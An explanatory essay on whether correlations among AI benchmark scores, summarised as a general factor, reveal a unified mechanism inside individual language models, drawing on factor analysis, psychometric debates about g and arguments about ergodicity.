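# Whether Correlations Between AI Models Reveal the Structure Inside a Single Model

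## The general factor across models and the question about one model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that produce text piece by piece. Developers and outside evaluators compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Separate benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and paid office work. Their scores correlate, so a model that scores higher than others in mathematics usually does so in programming too. A single statistical variable, the general factor, accounts for most of what the scores share. It is an open question whether this variable corresponds to anything inside a single model and, if so, what.

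In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Scores on quite different mental tests correlated positively, and he proposed one hidden variable behind them, which he called g. This pattern is called the positive manifold: scores on all tests in a set correlate positively across the people or systems that took them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says g typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human test scores. The share is often higher for language models.

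### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks in pairs. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories.

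Some of these correlations may rest on as few as five models, a small number for a correlation, because Epoch AI required each benchmark to share only that many with every other benchmark in the set. A wide range of release dates can also raise the correlations. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark Scores Are Well Correlated*. Two benchmarks that both go back to 2019 will therefore correlate closely, whatever they test.

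A larger and more even set of scores comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on the company's results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance.

### What a factor is

A small invented example shows what that sentence means. Suppose five models take three tests, with these percentage scores:

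| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| E | 70 | 65 | 70 |

The average in mathematics is 50, and the five models lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 steps of ten points from it. In programming the average is 45, and the same models lie −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2 steps away. Multiplying the two numbers for each model and adding up gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. Had the two tests ranked the models identically, the sum would have been 10. The correlation is 8/10, or 0.8. The same arithmetic for the other pairs gives the correlation matrix, which is simply a table of every test against every other:

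| | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Law | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so this is a positive manifold.

Factor analysis tries to reproduce the matrix from fewer ingredients. With one factor, it assumes that each model has a single value on a hidden variable and that each of its scores, once every test is on a common scale, follows a simple rule:

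*score = loading × factor value + remainder*

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores follow the factor. The remainder is whatever is specific to that test, including luck. The model also assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with each other and with the factor, so the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The square of the mathematics loading is therefore the product of the two correlations that involve mathematics, divided by the one that does not: 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 0.8. This gives a loading of about 0.89 for mathematics. The same method gives 0.89 for programming and 0.78 for law.

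A test's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which here is 80 percent for mathematics, 80 percent for programming and 61 percent for law. Statisticians call this share the test's communality and the rest its uniqueness. The three shares average 74 percent, and this average is what people usually mean by the "variance explained" by a factor. "Explained" means only that someone who knew each model's factor value could predict that much of the spread in scores, not that the factor produced it.

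Three loadings can reproduce three correlations exactly in an example like this, so the good fit is expected. Ten benchmarks are a harder test, because ten loadings must reproduce 45 correlations. In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, the loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The average of the ten squared loadings is the 75 percent figure.

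Many studies of AI benchmarks use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible from model to model. According to *A unified framework of principal component analysis and factor analysis* (2024), the main distinction is that factor analysis assumes a definite statistical model of where scores come from, while principal component analysis needs none. In the invented table, the first principal component accounts for 82 percent of the variance and the factor for 74 percent, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues chose factor analysis in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) because a single unusual test with widely spread scores can dominate a component.

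Fitting a factor model requires only the correlation matrix, so anything that produced the same matrix would yield the same loadings. The loadings alone therefore don't show that the hidden variable causes the scores, even though the model's rule, with the hidden variable on one side and the scores on the other, looks like a statement about causes.

### How far the factor depends on the table

The most recent large analysis agrees with the 156-model result. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, where 96 configurations (each one model under one reasoning setting) had scores on all of the 12 benchmarks it analyzed. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first principal component explained 79.4 percent of the total variance.

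To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real table with random tables of the same size. The first component carried 79.4 percent of the total variance, as much as 9.53 single benchmarks. In random data, the first component almost never carries more than 1.79 benchmarks' worth. The second component carried 0.91, which random data would often exceed, so the procedure kept one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors as an exploratory step, the first held 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks had in common. Published shares are therefore not always comparable, even when they come from the same scores, because some are shares of all the variance and others are shares of only the common part.

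The share of variance explained by the first factor differs across datasets. In the data behind *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), a single factor explained almost 70 percent, although up to three components explained more than they would in random data. Krakauer found 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on the kind of cognitive tasks that psychologists use with people. The first component explained 39 percent and parallel analysis kept two dimensions, so those results look more like the human ones in this respect.

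The number of factors is even less settled. Maimon and colleagues reported eight from 60 models and 44 tasks, using a looser rule that keeps any component that explains more variance than a single task, along with a target of 85 percent of the total variance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three correlated factors, the largest explaining 33 percent of the shared variance. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that do not meet the preconditions of factor analysis, including a set of tests broad enough to cover most of the relevant abilities. That seems fair, since a battery of ten reasoning-heavy benchmarks can hardly show a dimension that none of them depends on.

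The choice of rows matters just as much. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added human test-takers to a table of models, it could no longer fit everyone on one scale, even though nothing inside the models had changed. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single number per test-taker can't produce both rankings. The group's 2026 post, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, used four dimensions, which predicted left-out scores much better than one did.

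The widely used Epoch Capabilities Index is not independent evidence for a general factor, though it can look like it. The index gives each model a single capability score using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale and assumes a single dimension for simplicity. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its benchmarks, but the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

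### The question about one model

Each row in these tables is a model. If we delete every row of the invented table except C, only 50, 55 and 55 remain. We can't compute correlations from one model's three scores, so there are no loadings to estimate and no factor to find. The general factor describes between-model variation, the differences in score from one model to another, so it exists only when there are several models to compare. "Model E is high on the general factor" therefore describes E relative to other models, and does not by itself identify something inside E in the way that "this car has a large engine" identifies a part of the car.

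The general factor may or may not correspond to a unified mechanism inside each model, meaning a part or process on which the model's performance in many different tasks depends. Krakauer makes a similar distinction for people between psychometric g, a regularity in test scores, and psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Many psychologists accept that the regularity exists but deny that a single capacity causes it.

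Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* frames the problem for AI as telling apart two possible worlds in which benchmark scores look about the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

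The post's first principal component took about half the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. A weaker second component, only borderline in size against random data, separated out models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were nearly all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as only slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence also concerns differences between models, and a developer's priorities could produce this pattern in the scores whether or not its models contained some shared machinery.

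### Variation within one model

A frozen model has finished training, so its internal numbers no longer change. It occupies one row of the table, but it still shows within-model variation, meaning differences in its performance across items, prompts, sampled answers or altered copies of itself.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave models visual pattern puzzles in seven layouts, with 20 puzzles per layout. Gemini 3 Pro solved 65 percent of the puzzles laid out as a grid of nine but 20 percent of those with one shape inside another. The overall accuracy across the seven layouts doesn't show this gap, which is unlikely to be luck alone even with so few puzzles.

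The wording and format of a question also affect a model's score. On a text version of the puzzles, GPT-5's score rose from 54 to 60.5 percent when it had to write out an answer instead of picking one of eight, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56 to 38.5 percent.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it normally draws each next piece of text at random from a weighted list of candidates. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got a mean of 0.55, give or take 0.03, while Anthropic had claimed 0.65. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in evaluation settings, which often go unreported. Scores vary far more on some tasks. On an easy visual test of spatial memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the same set-up, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been very weak evidence of how well it does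 on the test.

Most of this variation disappears before anyone runs a factor analysis. Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across its evaluation settings, and Maimon and colleagues average over three prompts. These choices are sensible for ranking models, but they leave one number per model and test, which removes the structure within the model. Zhu instead gives each reasoning setting its own row. The table's 96 rows come from 89 distinct models, so a little of its variation is within-model variation.

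To understand altered copies of a model, it helps to know what the model is made of. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own changes. A layer has two main parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, for example from a name to a later pronoun that refers to it. The second is a block of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of incoming numbers and passes on a value that depends on that sum. The weights in both parts are the model's parameters, and training sets them. Designers do not normally assign particular heads or neurons to subjects such as mathematics or law, so any specialisation comes from training.

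Because a model is a file of numbers, researchers can copy it, damage the copy and run the benchmarks again. They can switch off a head, silence a group of neurons or remove a whole layer. This deliberate damage is called a lesion or an ablation. They can also alter a copy more mildly, for example by storing its parameters with less precision to save memory. The way scores fall from copy to copy is another form of within-model variation, and unlike variation across questions, researchers can trace it to particular parts of the model. A model also varies during training, as its abilities develop from one saved version to the next.

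There are three competing views of how the general factor relates to the structure inside a single model. The first is that every model has a unified mechanism that works better in some models than in others, and the factor measures how well it works. The second is that differences between models cannot by themselves show what is inside any one of them, because variation between individuals has the same structure as variation within each individual only under a special condition called ergodicity. The third is that the factor comes from outside the models, because increasing the parameters, data and computation that go into a model (its scale) raises all its scores together, whether or not the abilities behind them have any part in common.

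## The view that the factor reflects a mechanism each model has

Suppose a model does well in law, arithmetic and programming. On the mechanism view, it does so because all three depend on something inside it that works better than in most other models. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who defended this kind of claim about people, described g as "a source of variance in performance" in a 1998 passage that Kovacs and Conway (2019) quote in *What Is IQ?*

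Tests that look quite different rank language models in much the same order, and a single cause seems a simpler explanation than a dozen separate causes that happen to produce the same ranking. Language models also have more in common with each other than people do, since nearly all of them are transformers first trained to predict the next piece of text. If one relies on a general mechanism, the others probably do too.

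### Ilić and Gignac's 591 models

Later work often cites *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) for the agreement between tests. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many entries were near copies, because anyone can take an existing model, train it a little more and upload the result. They removed the most redundant models, then those that had disappeared from the site, and finally those with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. Names are only a rough guide to which models were built from the same one, so some closely related models probably remain, but two larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results.

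They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from a standard model of human intelligence: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They expected to find a factor for each ability, with a general factor above the four. The correlations between the tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

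The four-factor model failed, however. It gave two of the factors a negative leftover variance, which is impossible because a variance is an average of squares. A single factor also fitted poorly, even though parallel analysis had suggested one. Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller one behind the knowledge and reading tests. The model also let three pairs of tests correlate for reasons outside both factors. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81, while loadings on the smaller factor averaged 0.50. Because they chose this model after their planned one had failed, it needs confirming on other data. The general factor itself is better supported, as newer tables of scores also contain one.

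The 12 tests were a narrow selection. Nine came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and none tested spatial ability. The three tests of subject knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically interchangeable. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short tests, even though both used questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. Ilić and Gignac accept that the narrow selection may have inflated the general factor, but point out that even the verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

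Haznitrama and colleagues called their 75 percent factor strong evidence of a general capability, and also a sign that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. The more the benchmarks overlap in content, the less we can learn from their agreement about how models handle different tasks.

Measurement error partly explains why tests correlate more strongly across models than across people. Random error in a test weakens its correlations with every other test. Reliability measures how consistent a test's results are, on a scale where 1 means no random error. The median reliability of the model tests was 0.97. For a widely used battery of human tests, the reported figure is 0.88, but it is probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest model tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

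Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with parameter count across 577 models, excluding two very large outliers. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. For the smaller knowledge and reading factor, the correlation was only 0.11, partly because the gains stopped at about 15 to 20 billion parameters. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 percent of the variation in general-factor scores unexplained, and Ilić and Gignac conclude that other characteristics must matter too. They had no usable information on training data or most other features of the models.

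### Efficiency, intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may share "a common underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems". They note that a model converts text on every subject into the same format and learns from it by the same procedure. They use this mainly to explain why models perform more consistently than people, whose concentration and mood vary, but it also makes a common efficiency more plausible.

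Ilić and Gignac come closest to saying what the efficiency might consist of when they discuss mathematics. A set of questions on algebra and statistics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96. They reason that a model which is more precise, corrects its errors over several steps and handles symbols well should do better at many other tasks. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they had only scores and parameter counts, so they could not check whether any model works this way.

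They also doubt whether the factor measures intelligence. They take intelligence to involve solving new problems, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text may simply have learned a lot about every subject on the tests. They cite Watson, which IBM built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and which beat two of the show's champions in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that Watson would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. Ilić and Gignac therefore call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement. Krakauer overstates their position by reporting that they chose achievement.

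If the factor is achievement, the case for a unified mechanism is weaker. A student who crams for 12 exams can do well in all of them by learning 12 separate bodies of material. A good memory might also have helped with every exam, but we could not tell from the results alone whether it did.

### Psychometric and psychological g

The mechanism view is correct only if each model has a single capacity that causes its scores, which would be the counterpart of psychological g. Ilić and Gignac's figures show only a regularity in the scores, the counterpart of psychometric g.

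Kovacs and Conway argue that the word "explained" hides this gap. They say that a psychological explanation, unlike a statistical one, would have to identify actual processes, and that without them the factor creates an "illusion of explanation". They also note that a general factor follows mathematically when all the correlations between tests are positive, so finding one adds little to the observation that the tests correlate.

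They themselves think g resembles socioeconomic status. Researchers calculate a person's status from income, education and occupation, and a high status score doesn't cause a high income. Psychologists call this kind of variable formative because its components make it up. A reflective variable, by contrast, causes the measurements, as an infection causes a patient's symptoms. The mechanism view treats the general factor as reflective.

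According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), most psychological models of human intelligence also treat the general factor, g, as a mechanism each person has. Researchers have identified g with processing speed, working memory, control of attention and the functioning of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. After more than a century, they still do not agree on which of these, if any, is right.

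A real cause of the differences need not be a mechanism inside each model. Years of schooling, for example, can cause differences in exam results without being a part of any student. Jensen's phrase "source of variance" would cover schooling as well as a mental capacity, so a defender of the mechanism view has to claim something more specific. According to Burgoyne and colleagues (2022), a psychological explanation should identify the processes behind g and say why some abilities are closer to it than others and why certain tests form clusters. Ilić and Gignac's remarks on mathematics are a start on explaining closeness to g, but "efficiency" is not yet an identified process.

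### The argument from simplicity

One cause is a simpler explanation than many, other things being equal, but many causes, none of them general, can produce exactly the same correlations. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued this against Spearman in 1916. He supposed that the mind has many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a different sample of them, so tests would correlate because their samples overlap.

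An invented example with four components shows how this works. Suppose that a model's quality on one component tells us nothing about its quality on the others, that all four vary equally from model to model, and that each test score is the sum of three of them:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Programming | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Law | yes | yes | – | yes |
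| History | yes | yes | yes | – |

Any two tests share two of their three components, so every correlation is 2/3. A single factor with a loading of 0.82 on each test reproduces all six correlations and accounts for 67 percent of the variance. This loading and share of variance are close to Ilić and Gignac's 0.81 and 65.6 percent, yet no component contributes to all four tests.

A defender of the mechanism view could reasonably reply that these components are still quite general, since each one is used in three out of four tests. In such examples, the correlation equals the share of components that two tests have in common. An average correlation of 0.73 would therefore require tests to share nearly three quarters of their components, which is close to what defenders of the view claim. But this reply works only if the components vary independently. If developers improve all of them together,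 as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, even tests that share no components will correlate.

Psychologists have developed two main alternatives to the view that a single cause explains the general factor in people. Kovacs and Conway's process-overlap theory is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. According to this theory, several processes that control attention limit performance on many tests, but no single process is involved in all of them. Kovacs and Conway report that other researchers simulated data on these assumptions and found that a standard model with a strong general factor fitted well, as the theory predicted.

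The other alternative, mutualism, comes from *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), which showed that abilities that start out unrelated can become correlated by helping each other develop. Something similar could happen while a language model trains. For example, better reading might help it learn from mathematics textbooks. The finished model might then have well-developed separate abilities and no common mechanism, even though those abilities influenced each other during training.

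Simplicity is a reason to consider a single cause first, but it can't show that there is only one. Conway and colleagues point out that one general cause and a set of overlapping processes are both statistically sufficient to explain the correlations. A single factor also wasn't enough to fit Ilić and Gignac's own data, and they had to add the knowledge and reading factor and three extra correlations.

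### The argument from shared architecture

The argument from design is stronger for language models than for people. A transformer processes everything it reads, whether a poem or a proof, through the same layers with the same weights. Krakauer says the correlations are closer to a mechanistic general factor if they come from the transformer architecture and the training objective, and closer to a statistical one if they come from overlapping training data or from later models being better.

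A feature that is identical in every model, such as a shared transformer architecture, can't make their scores vary together. The argument therefore needs a mechanism that is present in every model but works better in some than in others. The shared design makes it plausible that models have the same kinds of parts, but we can't infer from it which part varies in quality, or whether only one does.

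It also doesn't follow that the parts form a unified mechanism. All copies of a spreadsheet program are identical, yet each has separate code for sorting rows and drawing charts. Language models could likewise all have the same internal structure, made up of largely separate abilities. Different tasks can be processed in the same layer by different neurons or attention heads, so researchers have to look inside the models to find out whether the tasks use the same circuits. Inferring one part within each model directly from one factor across models would be the fallacy of division, which assigns to the members of a group what is true only of the group.

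Krakauer tried to separate the two kinds of general factor using scores alone. He removed the first component from the scores of models released in two successive periods and checked whether the remaining correlations followed the same pattern in both. Across four benchmarks, four of the six pairs were negatively correlated in both periods, and the other two changed sign. He concluded that a broad split between reasoning and step-by-step execution probably reflects real differences in how transformers compute.

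The evidence for this is weak. One period had only eight models and the other had seven, and removing the first component pushes the remaining correlations below zero for any set of models. On Krakauer's five-benchmark set, that component weights all the benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. A model whose remaining score is above average on one benchmark must then be below average on others. Five sets of remaining scores with equal spread and a sum of zero would correlate at −0.25 on average, and Krakauer found −0.24. Even a real split after the general factor is removed couldn't show that the general factor is a mechanism.

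### Broad ability and a general mechanism

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim that is easy to confuse with the mechanism view. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argue that current language models already have general intelligence, by which they mean strong performance across many domains. They say that when judging other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads", and that the same should apply to AI (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their argument is about what models can do, so it could be correct whether the abilities inside a model were unified or separate. Co-author Leon Bergen told Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such systems.

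The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. Such a table would do well on every benchmark without any general mechanism, because each answer would depend on its own entry. No language model is simply a look-up table, but broad success alone doesn't show how much a model's abilities have in common.

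Improvement on tasks that developers had not worked on would be better evidence for the mechanism view. Epoch AI gives the historical example of early large language models, which were trained only to predict text from the web but began to beat systems that researchers had designed for particular language tasks. One would expect this in the "deep" world, where raising one ability improves everything. More recently, developers have been spending heavily on training data for particular industries, which suggests that improvement in one area does not always carry over to others. Epoch AI proposes testing models on a very unusual ability they were not trained for, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. Such a test is hard to choose because outsiders do not know what was in the training data.

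## The view that differences between models cannot show what is inside one

The mechanism view treats a variable that describes differences between models as a cause inside each model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that test scores from many individuals can't justify that inference. They wrote about people, but their argument concerns factor analysis itself, so it applies to language models too.

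### Einstein's intelligence

One example is the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. This claim treats intelligence as something that acted inside Einstein. A factor model seems to test such claims because it explains the scores by a hidden variable.

Borsboom and colleagues accept that the hidden variable may cause differences between people. For example, one group may have a higher average score than another because it is higher on the factor. They object to the claim that the variable causes one person's scores, because a cause has to vary along with its effect. When someone strikes a match and burns down a house, the states of both the match and the house change. In an ordinary factor model, each person has one fixed position on the factor, so it can't vary along with that person's scores.

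Borsboom and colleagues argue that the statement "if Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" is still a comparison between people, so it doesn't rescue the claim. We believe that Einstein would have scored lower with John's level of intelligence because we know that John scores lower, and we can't learn from that how Einstein's mind worked. Reading the statement as a fact about Einstein is the fallacy of division. They add that a thousand clean replications of the general factor would not change this. They leave open whether intelligence played a causal role in Einstein, but a factor model of differences between people doesn't include that hypothesis and so can't confirm it.

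They also describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. The description involves perception, memory and insight, but none of its steps involves general intelligence. A defender of the mechanism view could reply that general intelligence is the quality of one of these steps, such as how much working memory can hold. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but evidence for it would have to come from studying working memory.

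The steps can also differ between people with the same score. John may fail a puzzle because he forgets the pattern, while Peter fails it because he can't rotate shapes in his head. Two language models with the same factor value could miss the same mathematics question, one because it never learned the theorem and the other because it made an arithmetic error.

Psychologists have often switched without noticing between describing how people differ and describing what is inside one person. Jensen wrote in 1998 that g is "not a mental or cognitive process" and reflects only some of the differences between people. But Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* that in later interviews he treated a person's own g as a cause of that person's success at work.

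### Why height is different

Differences in height mean the same thing within one person as between two people. If we gave Einstein platform shoes, he could reach as far as someone who is naturally that tall, so nobody objects to the statement that he could have reached the top shelf if he had been taller. Borsboom and colleagues say that this equivalence remains to be shown for intelligence.

Intelligence would be like height under the assumption of local homogeneity, which is that a measurement model that fits a population also holds for each member. Suppose 70 percent of the people at John's level on the factor answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 70 percent chance of getting it right, or 70 percent of them might always get it right and the other 30 percent never. A single round of testing gives the same result in both cases. Local homogeneity requires the first case,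 and Ellis and van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this assumption does not follow from the others in a standard measurement model.

We can't check the assumption directly in people either, because we would have to ask one person the same question many times and wipe their memory after each attempt.

Some psychological variables may still satisfy this condition. For example, one person's mood could change from day to day along the same dimension on which people's moods differ on a given day. But distress might have one dimension in some people and several in others, even if a population survey gave a clear result. A perfectly stable trait would distinguish people from each other, but since it never changes within a person, one person's repeated scores would vary only through random error.

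### Ergodicity

The psychologist Peter Molenaar approached the same problem through ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that relates averages over time to averages over many systems. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions that normally distributed scores must meet to be ergodic:

- **Homogeneity across individuals:** everyone follows exactly the same model of change over time. In factor analysis, this means the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same error variances and the same correlations between factors.
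- **Stationarity over time:** an individual's average level stays constant, there are no cycles, and the relation between scores on two occasions depends only on how far apart the occasions are.

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* describes a spreadsheet with 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. If the process is ergodic, the average of one column, across people, equals the average of one row, across occasions. Molenaar concludes that if either condition for ergodicity fails, the structure across people has no lawful relation to the structure within one person.

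The conditions for ergodicity are extremely strict. If 20 percent of people have an IQ above 115, ergodicity would require every person to score above 115 on 20 percent of occasions. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues call this clearly nonsensical and conclude that ergodicity can't hold wherever individuals differ in a stable way. Language models certainly differ in this way, and ergodicity would require GPT-2 XL to score as well on average as Claude Opus 4.5. Any set of models that differ enough to be worth ranking is therefore not ergodic, and what matters is how wrong conclusions drawn from the population can be about its members.

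### Simulated people with different structures

Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade studied this by simulation in *The relationship between the structure of interindividual and intraindividual variability* (2003). According to accounts by Borsboom and his co-authors, Molenaar and his colleagues gave each simulated person a different factor structure. One person's scores varied over time along a single factor, another's along two, and some people's along as many as four. The loadings and errors also differed from person to person. They then analysed the whole group at a single point in time, as an ordinary study of intelligence would.

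A model with only one or two factors fitted the group very well, although most people in the group had some other structure. Even for those who did have one factor, the loadings in the group analysis did not match their own. In another simulation, Molenaar estimated each person's factor values twice, once from the group model and once from that person's own scores over time. The two sets of estimates correlated weakly, and in some cases negatively.

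The inference is also unsafe in the other direction. Hamaker and colleagues later showed that even if everyone has a single factor, the differences between people can have a structure of any complexity. Both results occur because people's average levels can follow a pattern quite unlike that of their ups and downs around those averages.

### Splitting the covariance in two

Suppose many language models each take a mathematics test and a law test many times, with a new prompt each time. The covariance of the two scores is the average product of their deviations from their means, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation.

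We can split each deviation into two parts. Let *B* be the gap between a model's own average and the average of all models, and let *W* be the gap between one of its scores and its own average. With *m* for mathematics and *l* for law, the product of the two deviations is:

*(Bm + Wm)(Bl + Wl) = BmBl + BmWl + WmBl + WmWl*

For any one model, *Bm* and *Bl* are fixed numbers, while *Wm* and *Wl* average zero over its runs. The two middle terms therefore average zero as well. If every model has the same number of runs, this leaves:

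*total covariance = covariance of the models' averages + average covariance within models*

The same rule holds for variances, since a variance is the covariance of a test with itself. Here is an invented example:

| Source of variation | Variance of each test | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Within models | 4 | −2 | −0.50 |
| Total | 104 | 88 | 0.85 |

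Within a typical model, scores on mathematics and law questions move in opposite directions, perhaps because prompts that ask for long step-by-step working help with mathematics and hurt performance on law. But someone who took one run from each of many models would find a correlation of about 0.85 between the two scores, and might well suspect a shared ability.

The total correlation reveals almost nothing about the correlation within each model. If scores on the two tests rose and fell together perfectly within each model, the within-model covariance would be 4 and the total correlation would be 94/104, or 0.90. If they moved in exactly opposite directions, the total would be 86/104, or 0.83. Every other within-model correlation gives a total between these two figures. Averaging each model's runs, as benchmark tables often do, removes even this small difference and brings the correlation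 close to 0.90 in every case.

The within-model part has more effect on the total correlation when the models are closely matched. If the variance between models were 4 instead of 100, and their averages still correlated at 0.90, the total correlation in this example would be only 0.2. In a table that runs from 2019 to the present, the models differ widely, so the within-model part has little effect.

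The two parts can even have opposite signs without contradiction. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues imagine that coffee makes everyone who drinks it more neurotic, while the people who drink the most are the least neurotic on the whole. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

On this basis, Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues conclude that group data give no evidence about structure within a person. This seems slightly too strong. The simulations show that a population can have one factor when most of its members do not, but they don't show how often this would happen. If a general factor is more likely when every model has a unified mechanism than when none has, finding a general factor is some evidence for unified mechanisms. It can only be weak evidence, though, because overlapping components, or developers who improve many separate abilities together, would also produce a general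 factor.

### Does a cause have to act inside someone?

Weinberger (2015) objected that a hidden variable that causes differences between people must also be a cause within a person. The argument relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which one variable causes another if setting the first to a new value would change the second. A variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of that population, and Weinberger extends this to at least one individual. Anyone who says that variation in g causes variation in IQ scores would then have to accept that changing John's intelligence would change his scores in the way the factor model implies.

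Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that there are two ways to change John's position on the factor. Suppose John is one standard deviation above the mean, which puts him ahead of 84 percent of the population. We could move him to the mean by making him less intelligent, or we could leave him unchanged and make everyone else more intelligent until the population mean rises by one standard deviation. His factor value is zero either way, and his test scores, measured relative to other people's, fall as the factor model implies. Whether John smokes, by contrast, does not depend on anyone else.

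Leaderboards work the same way. In the first section's invented table of five models, model C's mathematics score equals the average. If we delete A and B, C is ten points below the average, although nothing inside it has changed.

Borsboom admits that this reading is not especially plausible or useful, and defends it only as a logical possibility. People who study the neural basis of intelligence are looking for something in the brain, and changing the rest of the population would not help them find it. The mechanism view likewise needs Weinberger's kind of cause, where improving the cause would raise a model's scores on many tasks.

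But Weinberger's argument doesn't show that such a cause exists. Weinberger assumes that the factor is a cause and concludes that it acts as one in at least one individual, whereas the mechanism view is about every model. Borsboom also doubts the step to an individual, since the smallest group in which a variable acts as a cause may still contain more than one person.

### How much can carry over

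Some writers make a stronger claim than Borsboom and Molenaar need. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) describes differences between people as simply uninformative about variation within them. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018) compared the two kinds of variation in six samples of about 90 people each and concluded that group results generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic.

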